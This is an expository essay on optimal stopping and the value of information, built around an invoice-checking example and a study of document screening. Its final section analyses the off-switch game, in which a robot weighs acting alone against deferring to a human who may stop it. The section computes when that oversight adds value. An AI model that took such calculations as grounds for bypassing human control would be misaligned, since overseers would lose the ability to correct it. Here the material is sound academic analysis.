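The first check has a 2% chance of finding an error. If it does, her average rises to 2/51, or 3.9%, and she switches to checking the other 9,999 entries, which saves $0.92 on each, or about $9,215 in total. The learning value of the check is 2% of that, about $184. The check costs $3 and has a correction value of $2, so she pays a net $1 for $184 worth of learning. Under the two-rate prior, the learning value was about $400, because a single error changed her mind more.

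### Choosing the sample size in advance

The simplest plan is to check a fixed number of entries and then either trust the rest or check them all. The reviewer should choose the sample at random. If she starts at the top of the pile and the first few hundred invoices come from one familiar supplier, she may learn little about the others.

After a sample of n, she checks the rest if m is above 3%. On average, the plan improves on trusting the whole pile by

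(N − n) · L · E[max(m − 0.03, 0)] − n · (c − 0.02L).

The first part is the value of what she learns from the sample, averaged over the results she might see. The second is the sample's net cost, $1 per check. The table shows the result for several sample sizes.

| Entries in the sample | Errors at which she checks the rest | Learning value | Net cost of the sample | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
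| 50 | 3 | $2,412 | $50 | $2,362 |
| 100 | 4 | $3,176 | $100 | $3,076 |
| 200 | 7 | $3,609 | $200 | $3,409 |
| 300 | 10 | $3,764 | $300 | $3,464 |
| 400 | 13 | $3,830 | $400 | $3,430 |

The best sample has about 300 entries and captures almost four-fifths of the EVPI. The exact size matters little, since checking 200 or 400 entries instead would lower her expected gain by less than $60. A sample of 50 is clearly too small, but much better than none.

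Thyregod (1971), in *Bayesian Single Sampling Acceptance Plans for Finite Lot Sizes*, proves that as the batch grows, neither the best sample size nor the maximum number of sample errors at which the inspector accepts the rest needs to fall. This greatly shortens the search for the best plan. Few optimal plans had been published at the time, and Thyregod suspected that people thought the calculation too long even for a computer. With the prior and costs of the invoice example, the best sample is about 70 entries for a batch of 1,000, about 300 for 10,000 and about 1,000 for 100,000. The sample grows roughly with the square root of the batch size, so its share of the batch falls from 7% to 1%.

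### Deciding after every check

A fixed sample wastes checks when the early results are clear. If the first 50 entries contain ten errors, the reviewer doesn't need 250 more before she decides to check everything. She can reduce this waste by deciding after each check whether to continue sampling.

Let V(n, k) be the lowest expected cost, from this point on, of dealing with the entries that she hasn't checked, after n checks and k errors. With m as above,

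V(n, k) = min { (N − n) · m · L,  (N − n) · c,  c + m · V(n + 1, k + 1) + (1 − m) · V(n + 1, k) }.

The first term is the cost of stopping and trusting the remaining N − n entries, each of which is wrong with probability m. The second is the cost of checking all of them. The third is the cost of one more check. She pays c, and with probability m she finds an error, corrects it and continues with k + 1 errors on record. Otherwise the entry is correct and she continues with k. The third term already includes the value of correcting an error, because an error she corrects doesn't cost her L.

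She solves the recursion by backward induction, starting at the end of the pile. When no entries remain, V(N, k) = 0. With one entry left, trusting it costs $100 × m and checking it costs $3, so she checks it if m is above 3%. This gives V(9,999, k) for every k, which she uses to work out V(9,998, k), and so on back to V(0, 0). A laptop can quickly handle the roughly 50 million combinations of n and k.

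She doesn't need the second term if she can reconsider after each check at no cost. Checking one at a time costs no more than committing to check everything, and she can stop if the results improve. Chernoff therefore treats the problem as a "one-armed bandit", a slot machine with unknown odds that a gambler can play up to N times and leave at any point. Checking the whole pile corresponds to playing all N times. The second term matters only if stopping to reconsider is expensive, for example if the company has to hire a temporary team for the full job.

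*Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to Wald's problem, in which an inspector decides between two hypotheses. She stops if and only if the expected loss from accepting one of them is no greater than the cost of another observation plus the expected loss after it.

A reviewer who wanted to measure the error rate, rather than decide what to do with the pile, would need a different stopping loss. *Beyond Binomial and Negative Binomial* (2018) uses a recursion of this form, also with a Beta prior, to estimate an unknown probability. Its loss from stopping is the posterior variance, so another trial is worthwhile if it improves the estimate enough to justify the effort. If the invoice reviewer finds 20 errors in her first 100 checks, her posterior average is 14%, with a standard deviation of almost three percentage points. The estimate is still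 rough, but a rate below 3% is now so unlikely that she can go ahead and check the rest of the pile.

Under the exact plan, she stops after a certain number of checks, and that number rises with every error she finds. Chernoff and Ray compare this plan with a simpler kind that Frank Anscombe had proposed, in which an inspector stops after a certain number of checks if she has found no errors, and each error adds a fixed number of checks to that total. Anscombe's kind of plan is plausible because, in the invoice example, each error after the first takes about 33 more checks to offset. Her average falls back below 3% at 17 checks in total with one error, 51 with two and 84 with three.

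While a great many entries remain, she should stop only if the observed error rate is far enough below break-even. Chernoff worked out approximately how far, assuming she starts with only vague knowledge. After checking a tenth of a large batch, she should stop if the rate is 1.08 standard deviations below break-even, and after half the batch 0.56 is enough. For 10,000 invoices, she stops after 1,000 checks if the observed rate is below about 2.4%, and after 5,000 if it is below about 2.9%. Near the end she can stop as soon as it is below 3%. Chernoff warns against using the approximation for small samples, and after 100 checks it would require a negative observed error rate.

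### A limit on checks that find nothing

The reviewer can set an upper limit on a run of correct entries without solving the whole recursion. After n checks without an error, the EVPI for the remaining entries is

(N − n) · L · 0.97⁵⁰⁺ⁿ/(50 + n).

The information from further checks, however many she makes, can't be worth more to her than the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). The net cost of the next check is $3 minus its correction value of $100/(50 + n). She can stop once this net cost exceeds the EVPI.

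| Checks, all correct | Chance that the error rate is above 3% | EVPI for the remaining entries | Net cost of the next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | $4,361 | $1.00 |
| 50 | 4.9% | $473 | $2.00 |
| 100 | 1.1% | $68 | $2.33 |
| 150 | 0.2% | $11 | $2.50 |
| 192 | 0.06% | $2.55 | $2.59 |

After 192 correct entries, she wouldn't make another check even if it would reveal the exact error rate. This limit is safe but generous, since a real check reveals much less. At the other extreme, she would stop after only 16 under a one-step rule.

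Backward induction lowers the limit. She will stop after 192 correct entries, so after 191 the next check can pay for itself only by finding an error. If it can't, she should stop after 191 as well, and the same argument applies to 190 and below. After 106 correct entries, the next one is wrong with a probability of 1/156. Even if she then learned the true error rate for free, she would save only about $362 on the rest of the pile. The possibility of an error is worth at most $362/156, or $2.32, which is less than the check's net cost of $2.36. After 105 correct entries, it is worth at most $2.41 and the net cost is $2.35, so this argument no longer shows that she should stop. She can stop after 106 correct entries at the latest, and under the full recursion she would stop sooner, because she would have to pay for what she learned after the error.

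### Larger batches and larger losses

When every entry checked is correct, the number of checks needed grows much more slowly than the batch. With the simpler method that gave 192, the limit is 125 checks for a batch of 1,000 invoices and 259 for a batch of 100,000. Each tenfold increase in batch size adds 67 checks, because the limit grows roughly with the logarithm of N. Chernoff finds the same pattern in the exact solution and notes how little changes when N goes from a million to ten billion. This helps a company that doesn't know how many invoices the system will process before it is replaced.

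With the best fixed sample size, a reviewer gains less than someone who knows the error rate from the start. The shortfall is about $240 for 1,000 invoices, $900 for 10,000 and $3,000 for 100,000, growing roughly with the square root of the batch size. Chernoff shows that it grows only with the square of the logarithm of the batch size under the best plan that decides after each check whether to continue.

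The loss from an escaped error has a less obvious effect. The table varies only this loss and keeps the prior, the $3 cost per check and the 10,000 invoices fixed.

| Loss from an escaped error | Break-even error rate | Best choice without checking first | EVPI for the batch | Limit on a run of correct entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 6% | Trust the pile | $453 | 70 |
| $100 | 3% | Trust the pile | $4,361 | 192 |
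| $150 | 2% | Either | $10,925 | 314 |
| $1,000 | 0.3% | Check everything | $2,103 | 2,325 |

Information is most valuable when a missed error costs $150, because the break-even error rate then equals her average estimate of 2% and she is undecided between trusting the pile and checking it. It is less valuable at $1,000, because she would check everything anyway and could only learn that the system is accurate enough for her to stop. At that cost, she would need to see at least 284 correct entries in a row before trusting the rest looked better than checking it all, and she may reasonably continue well beyond that.

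These figures are only as accurate as the estimate of the loss. Deming argues that nobody can put a dollar value on an unhappy customer or on the business a company loses through a defective product. If the reviewer can't say whether an error costs $100 or $1,000, that uncertainty may affect the number of outputs she should check more than the first few dozen results do.

### Starting from the wrong prior

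A badly chosen prior can do more damage than a badly chosen sample size. Suppose a company checked 500 entries from an earlier version of the system and found one error. The reviewer uses this record as her prior for the new version, Beta(1, 499), which has a mean error rate of 0.2%. The EVPI for the whole pile is then about a twentieth of a cent, so she checks nothing. If the new version actually gets 6% of entries wrong, the company loses $60,000, twice what it would have cost to check everything, and she has no chance to discover the problem by checking. With the Beta(1, 49) prior, she would have started checking, and at a 6% error rate the chance of finding no errors in the first 106 entries is only about 0.14%.

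A prior that is too pessimistic costs much less in this example. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the reviewer initially considers every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, with an average of 50%. She now checks up to 240 correct entries in a row before stopping, instead of 192. If the system makes no errors, the extra caution adds at most 48 checks, or $144.

*Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) treats the uniform prior as a neutral reference for sampling from a batch, but lets buyers use a more informative one if they have the knowledge to support it. Since priors may differ, a vendor with years of good results and a customer with none could see the same 50 correct entries and reasonably disagree about whether to check the next one.

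## Why looking one check ahead can stop too soon

The full recursion for the invoice pile covers every sequence of results the reviewer might still see. A one-step rule, which statisticians also call the myopic rule, takes much less calculation. Before each check, the reviewer works out what that check would be worth if it were her last, and she stops as soon as that value is less than the check's cost.

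People use the one-step rule because the exact solution is often impractical to compute. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's textbook on optimal stopping, gives the example of observations that can each take ten values. After 20 observations there are 10²⁰ possible histories, which is too many to store. The invoice pile doesn't have this problem because two numbers, the checks made and the errors found, summarise everything the reviewer has learned. But if the pile held 1,000 invoices from each of ten suppliers, and she kept separate counts for each supplier because their error rates were related, there would be about 10⁵⁷ combinations of counts. The one-step rule would still need only her current counts and the possible results of the next check.

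### Stopping after 16 correct entries

Take the reviewer with the Beta(1, 49) prior, and suppose her first 15 entries are correct. An error in the sixteenth would raise her average error rate to 2/66, or 3.03%, just above break-even. Checking that entry costs $1.46 more than its correction value, but the check has a learning value of about $4.65, so she makes it. If the entry is correct, an error in the seventeenth would raise her average only to 2/67, or 2.99%. She would trust the rest of the pile whatever the seventeenth check showed, so that check has no learning value. It costs $1.48 more than its correction value, so she stops under the one-step rule.

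Yet the EVPI for the remaining entries is still about $2,026. Suppose she commits to 50 more checks. After 66 checks with k errors, her average is (1 + k)/116, which is above 3% if k is at least 3. The chance of that is

(50 · 49 · 48)/(115 · 114 · 113) ≈ 7.9%.

When it happens, her estimated error rate averages 4.06%, and checking the other 9,934 entries saves about $1.06 each, or $10,550 in total. The learning value of the 50 checks is 7.9% of that, about $840, and their net cost is 50 × $1.48, or about $74. The table repeats this calculation for other batch sizes, always starting from 16 correct entries.

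| Further checks | Errors at which she checks the rest | Chance of that many errors | Learning value | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None possible | 0% | $0 | $1.48 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.05% | $6 | $3 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.6% | $179 | $15 |
| 20 | 2 | 5.3% | $427 | $30 |
| 50 | 3 | 7.9% | $838 | $74 |
| 100 | 4 | 13.2% | $1,156 | $148 |
| 200 | 7 | 13.6% | $1,471 | $297 |

A single check gives the reviewer no useful information, but two together are worth their cost. Stopping after 16 checks is also risky if the system is bad. A system that gets 6% of entries wrong has a 37% chance of getting 16 in a row right, in which case she would trust the rest and lose about $60,000. The same system has a 1.7% chance of getting 66 in a row right.

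The same calculation answers the earlier question of whether a reviewer with the two-rate prior should stop after 40 correct entries. She should continue, because making 20 more checks, and switching to checking everything if she finds two or more errors, is worth about $200 for a net cost of $35.

### When one step is enough

In some problems the one-step rule is exactly right. Chow and Robbins (1961), in *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, identified one class of these, which they called the monotone case. Here, if the reviewer would stop now under the one-step rule, she would also stop under it at every later point, whatever she saw in between.

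The proof works backwards from the last check. When only one check remains, looking one check ahead covers all that is left. If the problem is monotone and the reviewer would stop now, she would also stop with one check remaining, so she can ignore the last check. The check before it then becomes the last, and the same argument repeats back to the present. Problems with no fixed end need further conditions, and Ferguson gives counterexamples in which the one-step rule fails without them. Problems whose payoff is a bounded reward minus a cost that keeps growing usually meet these conditions.

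Chow and Robbins apply the result to someone who draws repeatedly from a known distribution and keeps the best draw. Suppose a company asks an AI system for several versions of an advertisement. Each version costs $2 to produce and judge, and its worth is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The company should stop at the first version worth at least $80. If the best version so far is worth $80, the next has a 20% chance of being better, by $10 on average, so the expected gain is $2, exactly what it costs. The problem is monotone because the best version so far can never get worse, so the expected gain from another version never rises.

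Ferguson's proofreading example is closer to review. Suppose a report contains four errors on average, and their number has a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events. Each reading costs $30 and finds each remaining error with probability one half. Each error left in the report costs $100. The first four readings should find an average of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 errors, so they are worth $200, $100, $50 and $25. The fourth is worth less than it costs, so the reader should stop after three, however many errors she has found. This is because, under a Poisson distribution with a known average, the number of errors found is independent of the number that remain. If she suspects instead that this report may be much worse than usual, finding ten errors in one reading is a reason to read it again, and the problem may no longer be monotone.

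The invoice problem isn't monotone. Suppose the reviewer ignores the one-step rule after 16 correct entries, checks the seventeenth and finds an error. Her average is now 2.99%, and one more error would raise it to 4.4%. The eighteenth check has a learning value of about $421 and a net cost of less than two cents, so under the same rule she should now continue. This can happen whenever the error rate is unknown, because each error makes the next one more likely and more important. The one-step rule is therefore least reliable for deciding whether to trust the system, which is the question the reviewer most wants to answer.

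### Why a little information can be worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found a general version of this problem in 1984. Under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If more information is eventually worth something, its marginal value must rise over some range, which Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, call a range of increasing marginal returns. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) explains that a weak signal barely moves a person's beliefs, so it leaves her choice unchanged unless she was already indifferent.

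Suppose someone offers the invoice reviewer a quick test of the whole pile that reports either "1%" or "6%" and is right with probability a. She starts with the two-rate prior, a 30% chance of the 6% rate, and checks everything only if that chance rises above 40%. The test is worth

10,000 × max(0, 2.3a − 1.4) dollars.

A test that is right half the time is worth nothing. A test that is right 60% of the time is also worth nothing, because even a report of "6%" leaves her probability of the high rate just below 40%, the point at which she is indifferent. Above about 61% accuracy, each percentage point adds $230, so the test is worth $2,100 at 70% and the full $9,000 EVPI at 100%. If she had started with a 40% chance of the high rate, any accuracy above 50% would have been worth something.

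Researchers disagree somewhat about how far the result extends. Chade and Schlee point out that Radner and Stiglitz assumed a finite number of possible states and signals, which rules out most models in which people choose how much information to acquire. Chade and Schlee give conditions under which the result holds more generally. De Lara and Gossner (2019) use the set of beliefs at which each action is optimal to derive a necessary and sufficient condition for information to have any value at all. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that the answer depends on how the amount of information is measured. Additional information never has increasing returns under one natural measure, but under another its returns almost never diminish over the whole range.

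The invoice test shows why it matters how information is measured. If the test gave the true rate with probability q and otherwise gave no answer, it would be worth q × $9,000, so even a 1% chance of an answer would be worth $90. But a reviewer can't choose the measure. She buys information in whole checks, and after 16 correct entries the next check alone is worth nothing to her.

Increasing returns also affect how she should divide her time between several systems. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, study how to allocate a fixed number of measurements before choosing the best of several alternatives. They find that when many alternatives look identical, it is often better to ignore some of them completely than to measure them all equally. The reviewer faces a similar choice if she has ten invoice piles from unrelated systems, each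 with 16 correct entries so far, and time for ten more checks. Checking one entry in each pile has no learning value, while checking ten in a single pile is worth $179, even though she has no reason to prefer that pile.

### Looking further ahead

The simplest remedy is to look two or three checks ahead. If continuing is better than stopping under this limited plan, then continuing is optimal, because the best plan can't do worse than the limited one. But if the limited plan favors stopping, a longer one might still favor continuing. Ferguson therefore suggests that the reviewer use the one-step rule until it calls for stopping, then look two steps ahead, then three. This saves work because the reviewer does the longer calculation only when the shorter one gives no reason to continue.

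Another remedy is to value whole batches of checks, as in the table above. At each point the reviewer calculates whether any number of further checks would be worth more than it costs. If so, she makes at least the next check and then repeats the calculation. In a more flexible version, which Ferguson calls the "two-timer", she plans a first batch and, after seeing its results, either stops or makes a second batch.

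In the invoice example, no fixed batch is worth its cost after 60 correct entries. But suppose she makes one more check, stops if the entry is correct, and makes 50 further checks if it is wrong. The chance of an error is 1/110, and the 50 checks that would follow one are worth about $348 after subtracting their cost. That possibility adds $3.17 to the value of the next check, more than its net cost of $2.09, so she should make it. This plan usually ends after one check, whereas a fixed batch commits her to dozens before she knows whether they are needed.

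| How she looks ahead | Correct entries in a row before she stops |
|---|---|
| One check | 16 |
| Two checks | 32 |
| A fixed batch of any size | 47 |
| One check, then 50 more if it finds an error | More than 60 |
| Full recursion | Between 61 and 106 |

The upper figure of 106 is the limit worked out earlier. Ferguson gives a similar example, in which the aim is to estimate an unknown average. Stopping immediately looks best whether one looks one step ahead, looks two steps ahead or considers every fixed batch. But making one observation and then possibly 40 more is better than stopping immediately.

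The reviewer can also start from the one-step rule and repair it. *A forward algorithm for solving optimal stopping problems* builds on a method that Irle proved valid in 1980. At each point where she would stop under the current rule, she compares stopping there with continuing to the next stopping point. If continuing is better, she removes that stopping point and repeats the process with the new rule. The first round removes the stop after 16 correct entries, because an error on the seventeenth would make a run of further checks valuable. Each new rule does at least as well as the last, and under mild conditions the rules approach the best one.

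All this calculation takes time, which has to be weighed against its benefit. In about 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason, based on this trade-off. They treat a computation as an action that takes time and is worth taking only if it may change the next action. Deciding exactly how long to compute would be another stopping problem, possibly harder than the original, so they largely valued one computation at a time instead. Their approximation can fail in the same way as the reviewer's, because one step of calculation may not change the decision even when ten steps would.

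The expected value of perfect information is a quick upper limit on what better planning could be worth to the reviewer. After 16 correct entries in a pile of 10,000, it is $2,026, which easily justifies writing a short program. In a pile of 100, it is about $17, less than the cost of six checks, so she might as well use a rough rule.

### A trial on document screening

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, tested rules of this kind on real document collections. A search system ranks the documents, and a person reads down the list until they know enough to make a decision. Stopping rules in this field are usually designed to find a target share of the relevant documents. Fletcher and Stevenson instead compare the cost of reading the next document with its possible effect on the decision.

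In their first task, an adviser decides whether an inventor should file a patent application or abandon it. If an earlier document already describes the invention ("prior art"), the application should be abandoned, and finding one such document settles the matter. Let b be her probability that prior art exists and q* the probability above which she would abandon. Fletcher and Stevenson scale the payoffs so that wrongly filing is worse than abandoning by 1 − q*, and wrongly abandoning is worse than filing by q*. Then

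EVPI = min{b(1 − q*), (1 − b)q*}.

Let ρ be the chance that the next document is relevant and c the cost of reading it. In the simplest version of the rule, which they call Greedy, she reads on if

ρ · EVPI > c.

The test set had 500 applications with prior art in the collection and 500 that the researchers constructed to have none. The rule started from b = 0.5, so its prior matched the test set by design. The table shows results for q* = 0.8 and a cost of 0.001 per document. Decision agreement is the share of cases where the adviser decided correctly, and net utility is the average payoff minus the cost of reading.

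| Stopping rule | Documents read | Decision agreement | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3.4 | 0.891 | 0.225 |
| Rule learned from examples | 31.1 | 0.946 | 0.208 |
| Fixed budget | 100 | 0.958 | 0.142 |
| Stop where the rate of finds drops off | 1,621 | 0.995 | −1.372 |
| Certified share of relevant documents | 2,148 | 1.000 | −1.898 |

The last rule comes from *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021). It scores poorly almost entirely because of what reading costs. Deciding every case correctly earns an average of 0.25, so at 0.001 per document, an adviser who reads more than 250 documents loses money even if she is always right. She would earn 0.15 by reading nothing and filing every application. The greedy rule therefore captured three-quarters of the possible gain over reading nothing, while the fixed budget did slightly worse than reading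 nothing.

The agreement of 0.891 is an average over two groups of 500 applications with different error rates. The adviser can't make an error on applications without prior art, because she files when she finds nothing. When there is prior art, she misses it in about 22% of cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on the payoffs, which the researchers chose.

The rule is also designed to maximise net utility, while most competing methods have other objectives. Fletcher and Stevenson reply that a good score isn't automatic, because they fixed the payoffs in advance and the rule has no access to the right answers. They also tuned the competing methods' settings for net utility on separate training data. But the smallest fixed budget they allowed was 100 documents, and a budget of five might have come close to Greedy on patents.

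The second task was to decide whether to adopt a diagnostic test, which counted as good enough if it detected more than 75% of cases of the disease. No single study settles this question, and the evidence builds up across studies. The test data covered 68 decisions, with a penalty of 0.0001 for each document read. When the decision maker needed strong evidence to adopt (q* = 0.8), a version called Batch scored 0.223, against 0.210 for a fixed budget and 0.188 for Greedy. When weak evidence was enough (q* = 0.2), the fixed budget did best. It read 100 documents every time and scored 0.236, while Batch read 557 on average and scored 0.196. Batch made the right decision more often, in 94% of cases against 87%, but the penalty for the extra reading outweighed the gain from better decisions.

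Batch beat Greedy at all three levels of q* tested. The researchers suggest that a group of documents can shift a decision when a single one can't, which is the argument for valuing batches in the invoice example. But their formula doesn't measure this effect. Batch adds up the values that Greedy would give to each of the next K documents and compares the sum with K times the cost. This is the same as comparing the average value with the cost of one document, as a third version, Smooth, does. Smooth did worse than Greedy, so Batch's advantage may come from having to finish each batch once it has started. At q* = 0.8, Batch read only 3.5 more documents than Greedy on average and got three more of the 68 decisions right, a difference that could be chance.

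### A bound that fails for patents

No observation can be worth more than perfect information, so the value of the next document is at most EVPI. Fletcher and Stevenson give the same reason for an upper bound of ρ · EVPI, but it does not justify multiplying by ρ. That step is valid if the chance of finding a useful document is the same whichever decision is right, which may be roughly true of the diagnostic tests. It is not true of patents, where a relevant document can turn up only if prior art exists.

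Suppose q* = 0.8 and b = 0.5, and that the next document has a 30% chance of being relevant if prior art exists. Then ρ is 0.15 and EVPI is 0.1, so the stated upper bound is 0.015. The adviser would currently file the application. If the document is relevant, she abandons it instead and gains 0.2. If it isn't, her probability of prior art falls to 41% and she still files. The document is therefore worth 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.030, twice the stated upper bound.

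The formula counts the uncertainty about prior art twice, once in ρ and again in EVPI. As long as the adviser would file, it gives b times the true value, so it understates that value more as she reads irrelevant documents and b falls. With a cost of 0.001 and the same 30% chance, she stops under the formula once b is below 13%, while a correct one-step rule would have her continue until b was below 1.7%. If the probabilities are accurate, Greedy stopped too early in this setting and missed some prior art that was worth looking for.

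With q* = 0.2 the error goes the other way. At b = 0.5 the adviser would now abandon the application. A relevant document confirms that choice, and an irrelevant one lowers b only to 41%, still far above 20%. The next document is therefore worth zero, but the formula again gives 0.015 and she reads on. Reading on is the better choice, because several irrelevant documents in a row would change her mind. If each of the next eight has the same 30% chance of being relevant when prior art exists, reading them is worth 0.077 and costs at most 0.008. In the patent test at this setting, Greedy scored 0.201, compared with 0.15 for abandoning every application unread. A correct one-step rule would have stopped before reading anything, unless the first document had more than a 75% chance of being relevant when prior art existed.

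## When further review is worthless

The invoice reviewer eventually stops because further checks cost more than they are worth. But review can be worthless from the first output, even if it is free. This happens when no discovery would improve the decision, or when the decision could be improved but this reviewer currently lacks the skill, information or authority to improve it.

### Why free information can't hurt

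The British statistician I. J. Good published the basic theorem in 1967. Suppose someone has to choose an action and can first make an observation that costs nothing. On average, by her own probabilities, she does at least as well by observing and then choosing as by choosing now. In the notation of the EVSI formula, let

g(z, a) = Σₛ P(s) · P(z | s) · W(s, a)

be the part of action a's expected worth that comes from cases in which the observation gives result z. Then

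Σ_z maxₐ g(z, a) ≥ maxₐ Σ_z g(z, a).

On the left she picks the best action for each result, and on the right she picks one action for all of them. She could always ignore the result and take the same action, so being free to respond to it can't lower her expected worth. Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that the gain is zero only if every result leads to the same action or she is already certain of the result. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of this argument before Good did, in unpublished notes from the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

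Good's theorem compares an observation with no observation. The statistician David Blackwell found a way to compare two observations, which Marschak's *Economics of Information Systems* (1969) explains in terms of garbling. Suppose a reviewer is right about each entry 90% of the time, and her assistant passes on her verdicts but reverses one in ten at random. His reports are right 82% of the time and are a garbled version of hers, so nobody can do better with his reports than with hers, whatever their prior or the stakes. Many sources can't be ranked this way. If one reviewer notices only wrong amounts and another notices only wrong account numbers, the better choice depends on which errors cost more.

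Null information is at the bottom of Blackwell's ordering. It is an observation whose results each have the same probability whatever the truth is. Marschak calls an inquiry useless if it is worth no more than null information to a particular person with a particular decision to make. An informative source can still be useless in this sense, as was the test of the invoice pile that was right 60% of the time, because neither result would have changed what the reviewer did.

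### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires that observing something doesn't change it. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He is sure it's dry because he lit it to check, but the test used up the match.

A review can also change the behaviour of the people behind a system. Suppose the vendor of the invoice system checks its own output as long as nobody else does, which keeps the error rate at 1%. The company then starts checking every entry, at no cost, and catches half the errors. The vendor stops checking, and the error rate rises to 6%. Uncaught errors rise from 1% to 3% of entries, and the company loses $30,000 instead of $10,000. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee can break down in games like this, where one party's actions change the probabilities the other faces.

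The decision-maker must also expect to update correctly and to act on what she learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. A manager who dismisses every error as a one-off and takes every correct entry as proof of quality has a milder form of the same problem, and he may make better decisions without reviewing a sample.

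Finally, the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an action partly by what choosing it indicates about the world. Skyrms illustrates this with a variation on Newcomb's problem. A tester has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone, and a second box visibly holds $1,000. You may look into the closed box before choosing. If you followed evidential decision theory, you would refuse to look, because you know that after looking you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz goes further and calls the conclusion "clearly false" as Good stated it.

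### When nothing she could learn would matter

Under the two-rate prior, the invoice system gets either 1% or 6% of entries wrong. If an escaped error cost $40 instead of $100, a $3 check would break even at an error rate of 7.5%. Even at a 6% error rate, the check would save only $2.40 on average. The reviewer would accept the entries unchecked at either rate, so the EVPI for the error rate is zero and she should check nothing. A more accurate reviewer wouldn't change this, but a cheaper one might. At $1 a check, the break-even rate falls to 2.5%, between the two possible rates, so knowing the true rate becomes useful.

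If an escaped error cost $1,000, she would check everything at either rate. Sampling first to learn the rate would again be pointless, but each check would save an average of $22 by correcting errors.

A check that is worthless for one decision can be essential for another. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) compared two ways of producing 48 reports on forecasts of Singapore's electricity demand. A company could publish either the figure that an AI model quoted in its report or the result of the model's latest calculation. The two figures differed in only five reports, so checking the other 43 could not have affected the choice between methods. Rechecking those five showed that the methods were correct equally often. But when the researchers recomputed all 48, they found that each method was right on only eight. Someone deciding whether to publish the reports at all would have needed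 the other 43 checks too.

Review is also a mistake when it costs more than its information and corrections could be worth. Under the Beta(1, 49) prior, the EVPI is $4,361, so the reviewer can turn down a consultant who offers to measure the error rate for $5,000 without correcting anything, however accurate the measurement is. Even a free measurement isn't worth waiting for if the company loses $5,000 in early-payment discounts in the meantime. Marschak complained that statistical theory treated a sample as equally useful whether it took an hour or a month to collect.

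### The off-switch game

Even when the truth would be valuable, a reviewer who errs too often can make the decision worse. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this with a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow or stop it. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. Let U be the worth of the action to her, π(U) the probability that she allows it, and 0 the worth of switching off. Compared with the better of acting immediately and switching off, waiting for her adds

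Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately is worth 7 − 6 = 1. A perfect reviewer allows the action only when it is good, so waiting for her is worth 7. Her review adds 6, the EVPI for this decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reasoning as exactly analogous to the theorem on free information. If the reviewer knows what she wants and chooses accordingly, the robot never does worse by letting her decide.

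Now suppose she errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so she adds

7(1 − e) − 6e − 1 = 6 − 13e.

Review becomes worthless when the reviewer's error rate, e, reaches 6/13, or about 0.46. A reviewer who decides by coin flip (e = 0.5) does harm, because the robot gains 0.5 on average by asking and would gain 1 by acting without asking.

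This result is consistent with the theorem. Asking the reviewer is free but still lowers the expected worth because she has the final word. If she only advised a decision-maker who knew how often she was wrong, the decision-maker could ignore her when she was no better than chance and do the opposite of what she advised when she was usually wrong.

| Chance that the reviewer errs | Value if her verdict is final | Value if it is advice |
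|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 6 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | −5.7 | 4.7 |

A reviewer may make one kind of error more often than the other. If she stops a good action with probability e₁ and allows a bad one with probability e₂, her review adds 6 − 7e₁ − 6e₂. Even if she never allows a bad action, her review is harmful if she stops more than 86% of the good ones.

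Bui and Mai's data show that a reviewer's wrong corrections can outnumber its right ones. Haiku 5.5 answered 786 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, and AI reviewers then read its answers and could change them. Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 errors but changed 122 right answers to wrong ones, which left 762 right. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 errors and changed only 66 right answers to wrong ones, which left 813 right. Each reviewer had answered 803 questions correctly when working alone, so a company could not have used those scores to choose the one that helped.

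Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who errs less often when more is at stake. She allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. At β = 10, she stops the good action in the example 27% of the time and allows the bad one 12% of the time, and she adds 3.4. For a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive

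Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with its worth, U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her interventions depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose from her interventions if they were unrelated to U.

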